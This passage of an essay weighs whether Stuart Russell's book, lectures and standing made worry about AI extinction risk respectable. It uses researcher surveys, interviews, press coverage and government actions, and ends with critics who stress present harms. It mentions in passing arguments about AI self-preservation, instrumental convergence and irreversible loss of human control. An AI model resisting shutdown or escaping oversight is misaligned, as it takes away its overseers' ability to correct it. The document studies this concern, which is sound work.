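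The respondents were also different people. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so many could not have taken part in 2016. Some of the change probably came from newcomers who had always found the problem plausible, rather than from older researchers who changed their minds.

Respondents did not, on the whole, become more pessimistic over the same years. In each of the three waves, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines better than people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent every time, while the mean went from 9 percent to 14 and back to 9. The typical researcher had become readier to take the problem seriously without thinking a catastrophe any more likely, which is what one would expect if the concern had become respectable but had not persuaded many more researchers.

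More recent answers are gloomier. Portfolio reports that in December 2024 the median probability of extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent when AI Impacts asked the same question in 2023. A quarter of respondents said 1 percent or less and another quarter said 25 percent or more. The commentator Hanania concluded from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that "the field can't agree on anything". He is right that nobody should defer to an average of such answers. But such wide disagreement is also hard to reconcile with the old view that people who understand AI don't worry about it.

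### Important, but not more valuable

In 2023 most respondents called Russell's problem at least very important, yet fewer than a third thought working on it was more valuable than other work. This makes no sense to some believers in AI risk. A LessWrong post, *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, calls it "crazy" not to count the problem among the most important in the field. The post also includes, as a reply, the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that a problem is important because there is "a reasonable attack" on it, not because its consequences are large.

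The answers about difficulty support Hamming's explanation. In both 2022 and 2023, 57 percent thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI, up from 33 percent in 2016. A young researcher who needs publications can rationally avoid a serious problem if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

Russell had proposed assistance games as a reasonable way to attack the problem. But the number of people who thought the problem hard rose along with the number who thought it serious. If most of the field had thought assistance games promising, more people would presumably have rated the problem tractable as well as important. Russell therefore seems to have had more success with his warning than with his remedy, though this is only an inference, because the survey did not ask about assistance games.

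### How far to trust the surveys

Only 15 percent of the invited researchers answered in 2023, and those who find the subject silly may well have ignored the email. Katja Grace, who has led all four waves of the survey, responds to this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because it mentioned extinction. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of superhuman machines, the median probability of extinction or something similar was still 5 percent. These results are convincing evidence against the charge that activists produced the headline number.

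We don't know what the other 85 percent think. But the change in worry over time matters more than its level for judging whether the concern became respectable. If the people who answer are always somewhat more worried than their colleagues, most of that bias will cancel out when we compare one wave with another.

Eminent researchers, whose opinions strongly influence what counts as respectable, were less likely to take part in the surveys. In 2016 nonrespondents had about 4,500 citations on average, compared with 2,700 for respondents. In 2023 authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely as others to respond. Among respondents with at least 10,000 citations, 56 percent gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5 percent or more, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. The figure was 48 percent among those who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

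The people who ran the survey already had ties to Russell's cause. Allan Dafoe worked on the 2016 wave, and later that year he and Russell wrote the reply to Etzioni. Grace had written a report for MIRI. The Future of Life Institute, the Open Philanthropy Project and Bostrom's institute, all part of the circle around Russell, supported the first survey. Grace argues that she has little reason to please anybody because money for such work is easy to find. AI Impacts has also published the anonymised answers, which lets sceptics check its arithmetic but not its choice of questions.

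Survey answers depend heavily on the questions chosen. In 2023 researchers expected an even chance of machines that could do every task better than people by 2047, but put the automation of every occupation at 2116. In the same survey, the median probability of extinction was 5 percent when AI Impacts asked about "future AI advances" and 10 percent when it asked about a failure to control them, even though the first question includes the second and so its probability can't be lower. Individual numbers from these surveys are therefore rough. The comparison on Russell's argument is more reliable because the excerpt and the questions stayed the same.

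The survey's most serious weakness as evidence about Russell himself is that everybody who saw the excerpt also saw his name. A respondent who deferred to Russell would have given the same answer as one who followed his reasoning. AI Impacts could have randomly assigned respondents to see the text under Russell's name, under Yudkowsky's or with no name. A good chance of detecting a 10-point difference would have required about 390 people in each group, and the 1,322 who answered the question in 2023 would have been enough for all three. This experiment would come closer than anything else to measuring Russell's authority, but nobody seems to have run it.

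### What researchers knew about the ideas

In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, asked 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, whether the arguments about misspecified goals and self-preservation were sound. They split fairly evenly on each argument. Those who disagreed mostly said that designers would choose better objectives, test their systems or monitor them, which is roughly what LeCun and Pinker had told Russell. About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment.

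Gates spoke to the researchers more than two years after *Human Compatible* was published, when anyone who had read it would have known the argument well. The interviews suggest that many researchers took the concern seriously enough to discuss it for an hour but were hearing the details for the first time. However, Gates chose and explained the arguments, and people may be more agreeable with an interviewer than with colleagues.

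Severin Field found a similar gap when he surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such terms. Field took this as a reason to teach the concepts better. Lack of worry may also explain the unfamiliarity, since people who don't believe in a danger have little reason to learn the terms for it.

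Some of Field's respondents may have known the idea but not its name, because Russell usually explained it without naming it. Still, Field's figures are hard to reconcile with the view that Russell's profession read his argument and was persuaded by it. Many experts seem to have accepted that the concern was legitimate before they knew much about the reasoning. They may have been deferring to prominent colleagues, including Russell, or reacting to what AI systems could do.

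### How the press treated it

Most reviewers took *Human Compatible* seriously and liked it. Ian Sample in the *Guardian* called it the most important book on AI that year, and Richard Waters of the *Financial Times* praised its "bracing intellectual rigour". The *Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer enjoyed the jokes. James McConnachie in *The Times* thought the book significant, but found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical ones too easy. Even Leslie and Mitchell, who rejected the argument, gave it some recognition by responding to it in *Nature* and the *New York Times*.

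But reviewers had not ignored *Superintelligence* either, and it sold better than *Human Compatible*. If Russell's credentials made a difference, it should show in the reasons writers gave for paying attention to him. The clearest example is the *Prospect* writer who gave him a more careful hearing than Hawking or Musk because AI was his field. That is the effect his admirers claim for him, but this was only one writer, who still had doubts afterwards.

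Coverage of AI Impacts' second survey suggests that events mattered more to editors than credentials did. The group published its results in August 2022, including the finding that 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. By the following May, AI Impacts had compiled a list of ten notable citations of the survey. One was an academic paper from 2022. The other nine appeared in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, in places such as the *New York Times*, *The Economist*, *Bloomberg* and *Politico*.

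Two White House briefings show an influence besides Russell's. In March 2023 a Fox News reporter asked the press secretary about Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. Two months later, after the Center for AI Safety had published its one-sentence statement, the same reporter asked about extinction again and got a serious answer. Yudkowsky's claim was much more extreme than the statement, so the comparison isn't a fair test of who gets taken seriously. But by the second briefing many respected people had signed the statement, and Russell was only one of them.

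Journalists have also reported more than once that the concern has spread. In comments on its first survey, AI Impacts noted a recent perception that AI risk had become a mainstream worry among researchers. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that unease was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". The article described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. This looks like a real change, since in 2023 only 35 percent of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38 percent preferred faster progress. But the two surveys asked different questions and may have reached different kinds of researcher.

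### Money, institutions and officials

In 2023 the National Science Foundation, the usual funder of American computer science, opened a $20 million programme for research on safe learning systems. Russell had expected little from the foundation in 2014. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which was already worried about AI risk.

People from CHAI have also moved into industry. Anca Dragan, who wrote the off-switch paper with Russell and Hadfield-Menell, went on to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, where the former CHAI student Rohin Shah works on the same problems. This is probably Russell's most traceable influence, because his center trained people and gave them a publication record that a company could recognise. Tracing the influence of a book requires guessing what readers took from it.

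Officials began to talk about extinction in 2023. In May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in her annual address. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain then set up an AI Safety Institute and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead an international scientific report on the subject.

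Russell testified to the Senate during this period. But Sunak's statement followed a meeting with company heads, von der Leyen quoted a text signed by hundreds of people, and officials chose Bengio to lead the international report. On this record, officials treated Russell as one of several authorities, not as the person who had made the concern respectable.

Official acceptance has not been steady either. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI safety body the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the so-called doomers seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, as attention went to AI's economic promise and risks. The break-in at Hugging Face and similar disclosures by other companies revived their argument.

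AI company leaders now talk openly about the danger. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI told his staff that he, like Amodei, was open to slowing down, according to Insider.gr. President Trump took the opposite view that month, saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, Axios reported. He later signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside audits. The companies that would lose most from regulation have largely conceded Russell's point, but Trump, who has the most power to act on his warning, is one of the people least impressed by it.

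### People who say he changed their minds

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities and causes, wrote that *Human Compatible* "made me a convert to Russell's concerns". He contrasted Russell, a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists". This is the best testimony to Russell's influence, because Pearl credits the book with changing his mind and says why its author's position mattered to him. He wrote it as a cover endorsement, which readers don't expect to be balanced, but a scientist of his standing had no need to call himself a convert.

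Bengio also praised the book on its cover, calling it essential reading for anyone who cares about the future. He had already been sympathetic to Russell in the 2019 Facebook argument with LeCun. But by his own later account, he made AI safety his main work because of ChatGPT, which changed his expectation that human-level machines would take decades or longer. Russell's argument seems to have been in his mind for years, but he needed the surprise of ChatGPT as well before he acted.

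Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but had changed his mind. He too was responding to what the systems could do. LeCun knew Russell's case better than almost anyone because they had debated it at length, but he still rejects it, as does Russell's former collaborator Andrew Ng.

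These are a few famous people, and those who changed their minds quietly may have been more typical. But if Russell's authority had been decisive among his peers, more of them would probably have said so.

### Other explanations

Several possible causes of the later rise in concern predate the first survey. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Hawking and Musk gave their best-known warnings the same year, and the first Future of Life Institute letter came out in January 2015. Yet when researchers answered AI Impacts' questions in the spring of 2016, 63 percent still thought the problem less valuable to work on than others. These earlier efforts may help explain why 70 percent already called it at least moderately important. They explain the later rise only if they had a delayed effect, for instance by drawing in students who became researchers a few years later.

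Russell's Edge.org comment dates from the same period, so his own early efforts are part of the starting point too. His textbook may also have prepared readers for the concern, though less obviously. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a chapter on the history of the field, places the start of formal work on existential safety in the 2000s, when people began to reason about AI using decision theory. They were following AI research in general, which had come to model its systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. Russell and Norvig had organised their textbook around rational agents since 1995, and probably did more than anyone to make that the normal way to think about AI. Omohundro's argument is much easier to follow for a reader who already thinks that way.

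Between 2016 and 2022 Russell founded CHAI, published *Human Compatible*, rewrote the opening of the textbook and gave the Reith Lectures. The surveys are weaker evidence of his influence than they would be if nothing else relevant had happened in those years. In June 2016, as the first wave was closing, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the subject into a list of experiments that researchers could run on existing systems. One was about a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its reward didn't mention vases, a small example of Russell's neglected variable. OpenAI and DeepMind then built safety teams that published at the same conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

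Working researchers may have been persuaded more by well-paid colleagues at admired laboratories, who were working on AI safety and getting their papers accepted, than by a book for general readers. CHAI did the same kind of work at a university, and its first paper on assistance games appeared at NeurIPS in 2016. But the laboratories were bigger, and their method of learning from human feedback went into products. Progress in AI must have helped too, because a warning about highly capable machines sounds less fanciful as machines become more capable every year.

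So Russell plausibly contributed to the change among researchers before ChatGPT, as did the laboratories and the technology, but the surveys can't be used to separate their effects. The case for his influence on the press and governments is weaker, because most of the change there came in 2023, after ChatGPT, Hinton's resignation and the two letters. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* opens by saying that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and it aims to overcome this obstacle. Its organisers had some interest in making the obstacle sound large, but if Russell's book and lectures had already removed it, they would have had little need for a 22-word statement with hundreds of signatures.

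By September 2026 people inside the AI companies were saying far more alarming things than Russell had said on the radio. When a researcher left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, several prominent figures backed him, including Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Hinton put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 percent, potentially within a decade, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Experts still disagreed widely. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics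 professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 percent, others thought the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number.

### The objection from present harms

Researchers who study AI's effects on people today have a different complaint: as the concern became respectable, it drew attention away from the harms they study. Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, argued in the *New York Times* in 2016 that worry about superintelligence was distracting people from the sexism and racism built into systems already in use. When Russell and others signed the pause letter in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a well-known paper about language models replied that the letter ignored actual harms. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, the flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in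 a few companies. *Nature* took a similar position that June, urging people in an editorial to stop talking about a future AI doomsday.

Part of the complaint is about whose warnings count. Google had pushed Gebru out in 2020 after a dispute over that paper. When Hinton left the company in 2023 and newspapers around the world reported his fears, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, pointed out that he had not spoken up for Gebru and her colleagues. Hinton answered that their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his. Gebru was as well qualified as Russell to talk about language models, but she had not written a standard textbook or won a Turing Award. If prestigious people get the most attention, the dangers they worry about will tend to get it too, and these people are rarely turned down by faulty hiring systems.

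This is a fair criticism of how a concern becomes respectable, particularly through influence like Russell's. It doesn't show that he was wrong about the danger, or that attention to one harm reduces attention to another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the second claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern.

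AI researchers gave similar answers. In the 2023 survey in which 54 percent called Russell's problem at least very important, 86 percent saw the spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern, and 71 percent said the same of worsening inequality. Russell also discussed present harms at some length in his lectures and Senate testimony.

The experiments tested what ordinary readers worry about after a few headlines. Gebru and her allies were at least as concerned about who gets invited, who gets funded and what governments work on first, and their case is stronger on those points. Sunak devoted the Bletchley summit to the most advanced systems, and more than a hundred trade unions, charities and individuals called it a missed opportunity because the people AI already affected had so little part in it. Ministers have limited time for AI, and a summit on future systems takes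 some of that time. The EU, however, wrote most of its AI Act about present uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and kept those rules when it added others for the most powerful models.
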